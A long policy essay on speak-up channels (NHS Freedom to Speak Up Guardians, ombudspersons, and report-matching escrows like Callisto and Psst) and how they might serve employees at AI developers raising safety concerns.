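Unlike a safety representative, an ombudsperson does not depend on the votes of staff, who can remove a representative who keeps delaying their work. The largest test of such a role is in England's National Health Service (NHS). Since October 2016, every NHS trust, a public body that runs hospitals or other services, has had to appoint a Freedom to Speak Up Guardian. Staff can approach the guardian in confidence about anything from a dangerous ward to a bullying colleague.

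### The scandals behind the role

In the early 1990s Stephen Bolsin, an anaesthetist in Bristol, warned that too many babies were dying after heart surgery at his hospital. A public inquiry later found that he had been right to worry, but by then he had moved to Australia. At Stafford Hospital, where many patients suffered serious neglect between 2005 and 2009, the nurse Helene Donnelly filed about 100 reports on problems in the emergency department, but little changed and colleagues threatened her.

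The barrister Robert Francis led the public inquiry into Stafford. The government then asked him to examine how the NHS treated staff who raised concerns, and in 2015 he recommended a guardian in every trust. The idea was partly inspired by Donnelly, who by then had a similar job at another trust.

### How trusts chose and paid their guardians

Francis left most of the details to the trusts. The chief executive was to appoint the guardian, who would act independently, report to the board and have access to anyone in the organisation. Guardians sent figures every quarter to a new National Guardian's Office, which trained and advised them but had no legal power over trusts.

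Jones, Maben and colleagues (2022) carried out the main independent evaluation, *Implementation of ‘Freedom to Speak Up Guardians’ in NHS acute and mental*. They reviewed 34 earlier papers and interviewed 87 guardians by telephone. They then spent three months at each of six trusts, where they held 109 interviews and observed about 240 hours of meetings and other work.

Trusts had chosen 54 of the 87 guardians through a competitive selection and the other 33 informally, often after a senior manager approached them. One new director of nursing learned on her second day that she was also the guardian. When trusts asked staff what they wanted, the staff always chose a full-time guardian recruited through an external advertisement.

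Only 11 of the 87 worked full-time as guardians, and 44 had a day a week or less. Most did the work alongside another job, so their pay ranged from under £30,000 to more than £100,000. One guardian with no allotted time did not advertise the role because there would have been no time to deal with the extra concerns. At another trust, managers allowed the guardian six hours a week on the theory that a good system would produce few concerns. But a guardian hardly anyone has heard of will also receive few concerns, so managers cannot easily tell from a low number whether the system is good.

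### A nurse's concern

Suppose a nurse believes that her ward has too few doctors at night to treat patients safely. Under NHS policy, she should first raise this with her manager. If that fails, or she is afraid to try, she can contact the guardian, usually by email or telephone.

The guardian asks the nurse what happened, what she wants to change and who may know her name. The guardian then takes the concern to someone who can act on it, such as the medical director, and presses for a reply. The trust decides who investigates. If nobody responds, the guardian can go to the chief executive, the board member responsible for speaking up or an outside regulator. Afterwards the guardian should tell the nurse what the trust did, and ask whether she has been treated badly for speaking up and whether she would speak up again.

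A guardian can't hire doctors, close a ward or overrule a manager who punishes a nurse for speaking up. Jones and colleagues describe a case in which a ward manager complained about a lack of senior doctors, and her superiors moved her to a different job. The guardian and a trade union took up her case, and the trust offered her an apology and her old job back. By then some of her demoralised staff had left, and the guardian doubted that anyone would want to go back.

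Guardians can sometimes fix smaller reprisals quickly. One told a manager that imposing time off on a worker who had spoken up bordered on victimisation, and the manager agreed to reverse it. Another looked into a complaint about cancelled holiday and found that the worker had asked too late for the ward to arrange cover. Checks like these help distinguish retaliation from ordinary management, but a guardian with half a day a week can't make many.

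### What the figures show

By March 2026 there were 1,519 registered guardians in 820 organisations, according to the National Guardian's Office's *Annual Report April 2025* (2026). The organisations included hospices, private providers and family doctors' practices as well as trusts. The guardians' caseload has grown more than fivefold since the first full year of data, according to the Office's *Freedom to Speak Up Case Data* (2026).

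| | 2017/18 | 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 7,087 | 37,770 |
| Anonymous | 17.7% | 12.4% |
| Involving patient safety or quality | 32.0% | 17.5% |
| Person reported harm for speaking up | 5.1% | 2.9% |

Trusts accounted for 33,609 of the latest cases and 417 of the guardians, or about 80 cases a year per guardian. In most of these cases, the worker told the guardian who they were. This is encouraging because a guardian can ask a named person for more detail and warn them before doing anything that might identify them.

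The number of patient safety cases has nearly tripled, but they now make up a smaller share of the work. Far more cases concern colleagues' behaviour (41.3 percent) or workers' own safety and wellbeing (40.7 percent) than patient safety, though one case can fall under several headings. An ombudsperson at an AI developer might likewise spend most of their time on complaints about managers and have little left for concerns about dangerous models. The company could avoid this by appointing a separate ombudsperson for safety.

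The 2.9 percent who reported harm can't be compared with the much higher rates of retaliation in surveys of whistleblowers, because guardians may record a case before any reprisal happens, and many never hear what happened later. In 2025/26 guardians received feedback from 10,387 people, equivalent to about 28 percent of cases. Of the people who gave feedback, 75.9 percent said they would speak up again and 2.8 percent said they would not, but people who had left in disgust were probably less likely to reply.

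Jones and colleagues point to another discrepancy. In their interviews, 68 percent of guardians said that workers suffered for speaking up, while the official data at the time showed harm in about 5 percent of cases. Both figures can be correct, because a guardian who sees reprisals in five of 100 cases would say that workers suffered and would also report a rate of 5 percent. The missing feedback is a better reason to think the official rate is too low.

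The NHS staff survey includes people who have never met a guardian. In 2025, 71.1 percent of staff felt safe raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice, but only 55.5 percent were confident that their organisation would address them. For concerns of any kind, the figures were 61.5 and 47.6 percent. The overall score for speaking up was the lowest in five years.

The fall in staff confidence during a hard period for the NHS doesn't show that guardians failed, because staff might have been more frightened without them. Evidence about such channels is usually weak because the employers that set them up may already be the tolerant ones. The NHS avoided this problem by requiring every trust to appoint a guardian, but that left no similar trusts without guardians for comparison. The national figures also don't include how many concerns proved sound or led to a change, so they are little help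 in judging how well guardians sort warnings or whether patients became safer.

### Independence inside a trust

Jones and colleagues rated how independently each guardian could act at the six trusts they studied closely. Only one guardian received the top score. She had been a clinician with little experience of management, and once had to ask in a meeting what "comms" meant. She owed nothing to the senior managers, so she could decide for herself how to deal with them.

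Several other guardians had worked closely with the leaders they might now have to challenge. This gave them useful contacts and inside information, but made them more likely to accept the leaders' view of which matters a guardian should leave alone. Two guardians who repeatedly took up such matters described symptoms similar to burnout.

The evaluation recommended full-time posts, budgets and psychological support for guardians. The national office changed its guidance in response, according to NIHR Evidence's *Freedom to Speak Up Guardians need more support, study finds*, and in 2025 it reported that trusts were appointing more full-time guardians. But research described in James and West's *Future of F2SU*, almost nine years after the role began, again found wide differences in guardians' time, pay and support.

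### The end of the National Guardian's Office

In July 2025 a government-commissioned review by Penny Dash recommended closing the National Guardian's Office, and the office closed on 30 June 2026. The guardians remain, and the standard NHS contract for 2026/27 still requires them.

NHS England's *The future of Freedom to Speak Up* sets out who does what now. NHS England, the body that runs the health service, supports the guardians' networks, provides their basic training and collects data from trusts. Trusts are responsible for the rest of their guardians' training and must publish their names and contact details. The health regulator, the Care Quality Commission, checks the arrangements when it inspects trusts. The office's reviews of particular organisations or groups of workers have stopped, and national data collection from private providers and family doctors has paused for the year.

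Experts told the Health Service Journal (2026) that the takeover would have a "chilling effect" on staff. A guardian in dispute with a trust's leaders must now seek advice from the organisation that oversees those leaders. NHS England says it will keep this advice separate from its work on whistleblowers' disclosures. The old office was not fully independent either, because NHS England partly funded it and it was legally part of the Care Quality Commission. But it could publish criticism under its own name, and no other body has taken over that role.

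### How a classical ombudsperson differs

Many universities, companies and international bodies employ an organisational ombudsperson. The International Ombuds Association, the profession's main body, sets standards of independence, neutrality, confidentiality and informality. Guardians depart from all four to some extent.

An independent ombudsperson works outside the chain of management and holds no other post that could create a conflict of interest. But most of the guardians in the evaluation had a second job, and some were senior managers.

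Neutrality means the ombudsperson favours a fair process and represents neither the worker nor the company. Guardians are also supposed to be impartial, but their job includes supporting the person who speaks up. The guardian who challenged the imposed time off was acting more like a union representative than a neutral party.

The standard of confidentiality forbids ombudspersons to identify a visitor without the visitor's permission, unless there is an imminent risk of serious harm. They also avoid keeping records that identify anyone. Guardians promise confidentiality too, but they have to track cases, often by email. At one trust, someone found a worker's correspondence with the guardian on an open computer, printed it and gave it to the person the worker had complained about.

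Guardians are part of the trust's official procedure. The nurse can gain legal protection by speaking to one, because British whistleblowing law treats a report made through a procedure her employer has authorised as a report to the employer. An informal ombudsperson doesn't conduct formal investigations, and telling one something does not count as notifying the organisation. California's SB 53 might not protect a researcher who spoke only to such an ombudsperson, because the ombudsperson has no authority over her and no authority to investigate or correct the problem.

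### Reporting a pattern without naming anyone

Suppose five researchers on three teams at an AI developer visit its ombudsperson over two months. Each says that managers have been cutting the time for safety tests, and none knows about the others. With their permission, the ombudsperson tells the head of research that people on several teams have reported these cuts. The head of research can then check the test schedules without learning who complained. The ombudsperson can also tell each researcher that others share the worry, which may be enough to make some of them willing to sign something together.

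This works less well when few people could have known about the problem. If all five belonged to a team of six, the report would nearly identify them. The ombudsperson could refuse to report any pattern until it involved, for example, three people on at least two teams, but that might mean waiting until after the model's release. In urgent cases, a better approach is to find another reason to ask, such as by suggesting that the company audit test times on every team.

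Guardians have had the same difficulty with data on ethnicity. Most of those in the evaluation didn't collect it, and one feared it would identify people in small units. Another included it in reports covering the whole trust but left it out of reports on small groups, so the board could still see the pattern, though in less detail.

Someone also needs time to look for patterns across cases. Several guardians said they could only react to individual cases and never saw the bigger picture, and many boards asked for no analysis beyond basic counts. Trusts that put effort into this found problems that had been hidden. At the Royal Wolverhampton trust, a volunteer "champion" from the facilities staff helped porters raise concerns that the guardians had not heard before.

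### The case against, and the replies

The most obvious objection is that nobody can be independent of the organisation that pays them. The evaluation partly supports this, since familiarity with senior leaders limited several guardians even though nobody had threatened their jobs. An AI developer could reduce the problem by recruiting an ombudsperson from outside, for a fixed term, and letting only the board dismiss them. It could also hire an outside firm, as some health organisations do, but a firm that wants its contract renewed also has reasons to be tactful. Getting access to managers probably requires some dependence on the organisation. One senior guardian found that managers answered her promptly, while junior guardians struggled to get a response, though she also thought her rank put some staff off.

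Critics also argue that a neutral ombudsperson can't defend anyone. A researcher facing dismissal needs somebody on her side, but an ombudsperson who took her side would soon lose the managers' trust. The usual reply is that the ombudsperson can send her to a lawyer or a union and keep talking to both sides. American AI developers have no recognised unions, so there she could only be sent to a lawyer. The Hanford councils solved this better by giving advocates and neutral members separate seats.

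The legal objection is harder to answer, because American courts disagree on whether an ombudsperson can keep conversations out of a lawsuit. In 1991 a federal court in Missouri refused to let a dismissed worker question the ombudsman of McDonnell Douglas, an aircraft maker. Six years later, in another case about the company, a federal appeals court declined to recognise a privilege for such conversations, because the company had not shown that staff would stop talking to the ombudsman without it. Ombudspersons respond by keeping few notes and asking visitors to agree not to call them as witnesses. This helps, but a court need not honour the agreement, and ombudspersons should say so at the first meeting. With few notes, a worker may also struggle to prove later that she raised the concern.

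More generally, appointing someone to listen doesn't make managers act. Martin, Chew and Dixon-Woods (2018) interviewed 51 senior figures in and around the NHS for *Senior stakeholder views on policies to foster a culture of openness*. The interviewees thought new procedures would not be enough without a change in culture, and the staff survey seven years later suggests they were right.

### An ombudsperson for AI developers

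No leading AI developer is publicly known to have an ombudsperson for safety concerns. None named one in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, though one company's answer to that question appears to be missing.

Detailed proposals for one are also scarce, but several come close. Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, argued in 2023 that developers need an internal audit team that reports to the board and can serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. Auditors would be better able than an ombudsperson to establish whether a team had skipped a test, because they can demand the records. But they investigate formally, so an employee with only a vague worry may prefer to talk to someone who won't open a case.

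Other proposals would place the role outside the companies. *Call on AI companies* repeats the "Right to Warn" letter's demand for an anonymous route to an independent organisation. In 2024 the legal scholar Kevin Frazier proposed a hotline where AI workers could talk through a worry with an expert before deciding whether to report it. The AI Whistleblower Initiative runs a smaller service called Third Opinion, which lets insiders ask independent experts questions anonymously and without sharing confidential information. The service exists to help insiders, so it isn't neutral, and it has no agreed route to a company's board.

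Unlike an internal ombudsperson, a shared one with such routes into several companies could warn the boards of two rival developers when researchers at both described the same flaw in how their companies monitor models. The ombudsperson wouldn't have to tell either board which competitor was involved. If the companies all paid into a common fund in advance, no single one could end the arrangement by cutting the budget. But each would have to give staff written permission to discuss confidential work with the ombudsperson, or a researcher could lose her job for using the service.

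An internal ombudsperson would be quicker to set up and could already help with questions about the rules. Before the dismissals of October 2026, an OpenAI researcher unsure what she could discuss with METR might have asked an ombudsperson without drawing attention to herself. If several people had asked the same question, the ombudsperson could have told management that its policy was unclear before anyone was accused of breaking it.

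## Systems that hold reports until others match them

An information escrow keeps each report sealed until another one matches it, so connecting reports doesn't depend on an ombudsperson noticing that several visitors share a worry. *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) develops the idea in detail, mainly for sexual harassment at universities.

### Why nobody wants to report first

A student harassed by a professor may be willing to back up another student's complaint but not to make the first one. If she complains alone, it is her word against his, and she can't know whether anyone will join her. She may also be unsure whether what he did counts as harassment, and would feel surer if she knew others had objected.

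With an escrow, a student writes a report about a professor, and a trusted outsider keeps it sealed until another student names the same professor. Both reports then go to the university together. Neither student knows whether she reported first, so neither can have copied the other unless they colluded.

An escrow can also reduce the number of complaints that reach anyone, because some people who would have complained openly will use it instead and never find a match. Ayres and Unkovic simulated this with professors who harass between one and four students. They assumed that 10 percent of victims would complain openly without an escrow, and that 5 percent of those victims would use an escrow instead if one existed, as would 15 percent of those who would otherwise have stayed silent.

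With a threshold of two reports, the average chance that the university investigates a harasser rose from 27.3 to 31.2 percent. About three-quarters of sealed reports were never released, rising to 97 percent with a threshold of three. Under the alternative assumption that 70 percent of victims would complain openly, the escrow slightly reduced investigations. The inputs came from informally asking professors and students, so the results show only when an escrow could help. Several people must have seen the problem, and most of them must be keeping quiet about it.

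### Callisto

The non-profit Callisto brought the idea to American campuses in 2015. LMU, a university in Los Angeles, offered its students the early version, which let them save a dated record, report to the university at once, or enter a matching system. The matching system gave a student's name to the university only if another student reported the same person.

Callisto later took the university out of the process. The New York Health Foundation, which funded its work, described plans to connect victims of repeat offenders to an attorney rather than to the campus office that handles sex discrimination. In the current version, Callisto Vault, a survivor enters something unique to the offender, such as a phone number or social media account, because two people can share a name. According to Callisto, a legal options counsellor reviews each match and then contacts each survivor separately.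 Callisto doesn't notify the university or the police of a match, and the survivors decide whether to make a formal complaint.

Callisto's rules give survivors more control than Ayres and Unkovic wanted, because two people can match and both still decide to do nothing. Ayres and Unkovic preferred to send matched reports straight to the authorities, so that each person could rely on the others' reports and nobody could make a false one just to find out who else had complained.

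Callisto's *Revolutionizing Support for Survivors of Sexual Assault* reports that more than half a million students on 38 campuses had access to the service by the 2021–22 academic year, though most of them will never need to use it. Callisto has said that students who visited its early campus site were several times more likely to report than other survivors. But people who look for a reporting site are probably more inclined to report anyway, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of matching from that of a clear website.

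### Psst and its Safe

Psst, a non-profit that supports technology workers, opened a similar service called the Safe in January 2025, which also accepts government employees. CJR's *Whisper Networking* (2025) reports that Psst's co-founder Jennifer Gibson had previously seen three insiders at Meta who each knew part of a story about how the company moderated posts on the war in Gaza. Each was working with a different journalist or campaign group, and the story never came out. A match can therefore add missing evidence as well as a second person reporting the concern.

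Suppose an OpenAI researcher wants to record that the company skipped a test. She writes a description on her own device and can tag it with the company, her department and the type of concern. Under the terms Psst set out in late 2025, she can ask to speak to a lawyer at once, wait for a matching report, or store a dated record that nobody else reads.

If she waits, Psst's lawyers compare the tags by hand. When two sets of tags match, a lawyer decrypts both reports to check that they concern the same thing, then contacts each person separately. Neither learns who the other is unless both agree. The lawyers can then advise them on approaching a regulator, a member of Congress or a journalist, together or separately. Jones (2025) reports in *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight* that Psst also has outside lawyers who work free or for a share of any award, for example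 if a company fires someone for raising a concern.

Matching has been the least used part of the service. GIJN's *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers* reports that Psst received roughly 100 requests for support in its first year, including 55 through the Safe. Most people wanted a lawyer straight away. Gibson said the system had found at least one match but could give no details. Psst's best-known cases don't show whether matching works either. A group of former Microsoft employees had disclosed the company's work for oil firms before the Safe opened, and WhatsApp's former head of security, Attaullah Baig, went public under his own name.

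Users must also trust Psst, because its lawyers hold the key to the reports. *Identity Verification and Collective Safety with Psst*, from Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab, describes prototypes built by the lab's researchers that would reduce this dependence. One prototype splits each encrypted report into fragments on independent servers, which release the fragments only when enough matching reports have arrived. Another lets people prove where they work without giving Psst their names. In one version, they send a unique code disguised as a shopping list from their work email. In late 2026, Psst's *Safe* still described encrypted matching as a future feature.

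### Advice first, and signatures that wait

Before they report anything, many insiders want to know whether their concerns are justified. Staff at the AI Whistleblower Initiative's (AIWI) Third Opinion service help them phrase a question that reveals nothing confidential, then find suitable experts and pass the answers back. This can take several weeks. AIWI's *Third Opinion* gives the example of an employee whose company doesn't publish its test results and who asks when a laboratory should publish them.

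This could improve later reports, since someone with a mistaken worry can drop it without accusing anyone. But experts can only judge the question they receive, and the employee may have to leave out the detail that makes a flaw dangerous. If the employee is still worried after hearing from the experts, AIWI refers them to specialist lawyers and helps find money for fees. It also points insiders to The Signals Network, which offers legal and psychological support, and LASST, another organisation that helps whistleblowers.

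Conditional signatures apply the escrow idea to open letters by hiding names until enough people have signed. The web app Spartacus offers this for campaigns in general, and Free Our Knowledge has used it for academics' pledges to change how they publish. No AI staff are publicly known to have used either for an open letter.

Each signer could also choose their own threshold. In an example from Ayres and Unkovic, five people in turn ask for at least 4, 99, 2, 3 and 4 participants. Among the first four people, no group is large enough for all its members. The fifth completes a group of four with those who asked for 4, 2 and 3, so the system can release their names while the person who asked for 99 stays hidden. However, Ayres and Unkovic preferred one threshold for everyone, because people would find individual thresholds hard to understand and because their simulation suggested that these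 would reveal fewer cases.

### Five witnesses to one hazard

Suppose five employees have seen the same hazard, and each independently deposits a report with probability 0.4. The chance that nobody does is 0.6⁵, or 7.8 percent, and the chance that exactly one does is 5 × 0.4 × 0.6⁴, or 25.9 percent. The chance that at least two do is therefore 66.3 percent. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of witnesses.

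| Witnesses | At least one report | At least two | At least three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 64% | 16% | 0% |
| 3 | 78% | 35% | 6% |
| 5 | 92% | 66% | 32% |
| 10 | 99% | 95% | 83% |

These systems never release a report of a hazard that only one person has seen, however serious the hazard is. This is a severe limitation at AI developers, where a single researcher may have run the decisive test. Raising the threshold from two reports to three halves the chance of release with five witnesses but reduces it much less with ten.

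Whether these odds are good depends on what would happen without an escrow. If each of the five witnesses would report openly with probability 0.1, the chance of at least one open report would be 41 percent. An escrow with a threshold of two is more likely than that to release reports, and one with a threshold of three is less likely. The threshold of two keeps its advantage as long as each witness's probability of reporting openly is below about 0.2.

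The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that people decide independently, when colleagues share a manager and hear the same rumours. If the probability of depositing a report is 0.7 at half of companies and 0.1 at the other half, the average is still 0.4, but the chance of at least two reports falls to 53 percent. Nearly all the releases then come from the companies where people are less afraid.

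Reports about a hazard are also harder to match than reports about a harasser, who can be identified by a phone number. One researcher might label a monitoring failure "security" and another "AI safety". If researchers chose between those two labels at random, any two reports would have a 50 percent chance of matching. Broader labels would produce more matches, but also more false ones for lawyers to read and reject.

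### Blurred reports and weaker accusations

In *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019), the economists Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel model an organisation that relies on reports it can't verify about someone who can retaliate. That person never sees the reports but does see whether the organisation steps in. If it steps in only after a report, the intervention reveals that someone spoke, so the person can threaten to punish people after any intervention, and that threat will keep them quiet.

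They propose sometimes intervening without a report, so that an intervention is weaker evidence that someone reported. Suppose a company has 100 teams, and someone reports a skipped test in five of them. If the board audits only those five, every audit reveals that someone on the team reported. If it also audits 20 percent of the other 95 teams at random, only about a fifth of the 24 audited teams have a reporter. The manager's threat also becomes less effective, because a researcher who keeps quiet may face an audit and its consequences anyway. The board has to keep to this policy and pay for audits that find nothing.

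In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023) tested a related method in a phone survey of workers at a Bangladeshi clothing company. They told some workers that the survey would randomly record a share of "no" answers as "yes". A recorded "yes" then did not prove that a worker had complained, but the researchers could still estimate the true rate by subtracting the expected number of switched answers. With this method, reported physical harassment almost quadrupled from 1.5 percent. This is good evidence that deniability makes people more willing to report, although the method measures only how common a problem is and wouldn't identify which team skipped a test.

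Harry Pei and Bruno Strulovici raise a problem with requiring several accusers in *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility*. In their model, a possible offender can wrong several people, each of whom knows only what happened to them. Accusers risk retaliation if their accusation fails, and grudges or loyalties affect what some people say. Punishment is severe, and a judge convicts if it is likely enough that the accused did at least one of the things alleged.

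Suppose a manager might press one or both of two researchers to hide a failed test, and will lose his job only if both accuse him. Pressing both is dangerous, so he presses at most one. The researcher he has pressed can infer that her colleague probably has no complaint, so she expects to be the only accuser and keeps quiet. Her colleague may accuse him anyway out of dislike, hoping that she has a real complaint and will report it. Accusations then become weaker evidence of what the manager did, because they depend more on who dislikes him. In the model, a milder punishment or judging each accusation separately can make reports more informative and deter more wrongdoing.

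The result applies less to five researchers who have all seen the same failed test, since each has good reason to think the others saw it too. An escrow also protects someone whose accusation is not matched. But the model gives a reason not to treat two matched complaints about a manager as automatic proof, especially if everyone knows that two are required.

### Delay, false reports and legal exposure

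No one acts on a sealed report while it waits for a match. If a release is three weeks away and a second witness is still deciding whether to report, the match may come only after the model is public. Ayres and Unkovic would let depositors turn a sealed report into an ordinary complaint at any time, and have the escrow warn them before a legal deadline passes. The warning would help, given the six-month limit in US labour law. An employee who sees an imminent danger is probably better off using a direct channel from the start.

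Two colleagues with a grudge could agree to deposit matching false reports. A manager could also deposit one to find out whether anybody had complained about him. Checking that depositors work at the company wouldn't stop him, because he works there too. Ayres and Unkovic would let the escrow reject reports made in bad faith and stop people from withdrawing a deposit for a year or two, so that nobody could test the system and then back out. Psst speaks to each person separately, which should catch some false reports and keeps a manager who deposits one from learning a complainant's name.

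A company could also go to court for the stored reports. Psst relies on legal privilege, which protects confidential communications between lawyers and people seeking their advice, and asks anyone who wants contact to confirm that they are seeking legal advice. TIME notes that an opponent could still sue for the decryption key, and that privilege works only against people who respect the law. Splitting the key among several servers would make a single court order less useful. Third Opinion deletes conversations after 21 days of inactivity, which limits what a company could obtain.

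Depositing a report may break a confidentiality agreement. Privilege can keep a conversation with a lawyer out of court, but it doesn't permit an employee to copy test results. AIWI's *Psst.org* therefore tells insiders not to attach documents to their first message. Hush Line's *Submit a message to Jennifer Gibson*, a page for sending encrypted tips, advises people to see a lawyer before taking confidential material from work, and warns that they can sometimes lose legal protection by going to journalists first. A personal device isn't completely safe either, since OpenAI reportedly checked the phones of the researchers it dismissed in October 2026.

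An AI developer could remove the contractual risk by giving staff written permission to use an outside escrow. Running one itself would be harder. US employers can be liable for harassment they should have known about, so Ayres and Unkovic recommend keeping an escrow legally separate from the employer. A developer holding sealed warnings about a dangerous model would face a similar problem. A state attorney general could run the escrow instead, and California already protects some AI staff who report to its attorney general. But an official who had read a credible warning of mass casualties could hardly hold it until a second one arrived, so a public escrow would need to release the most serious reports without a match.
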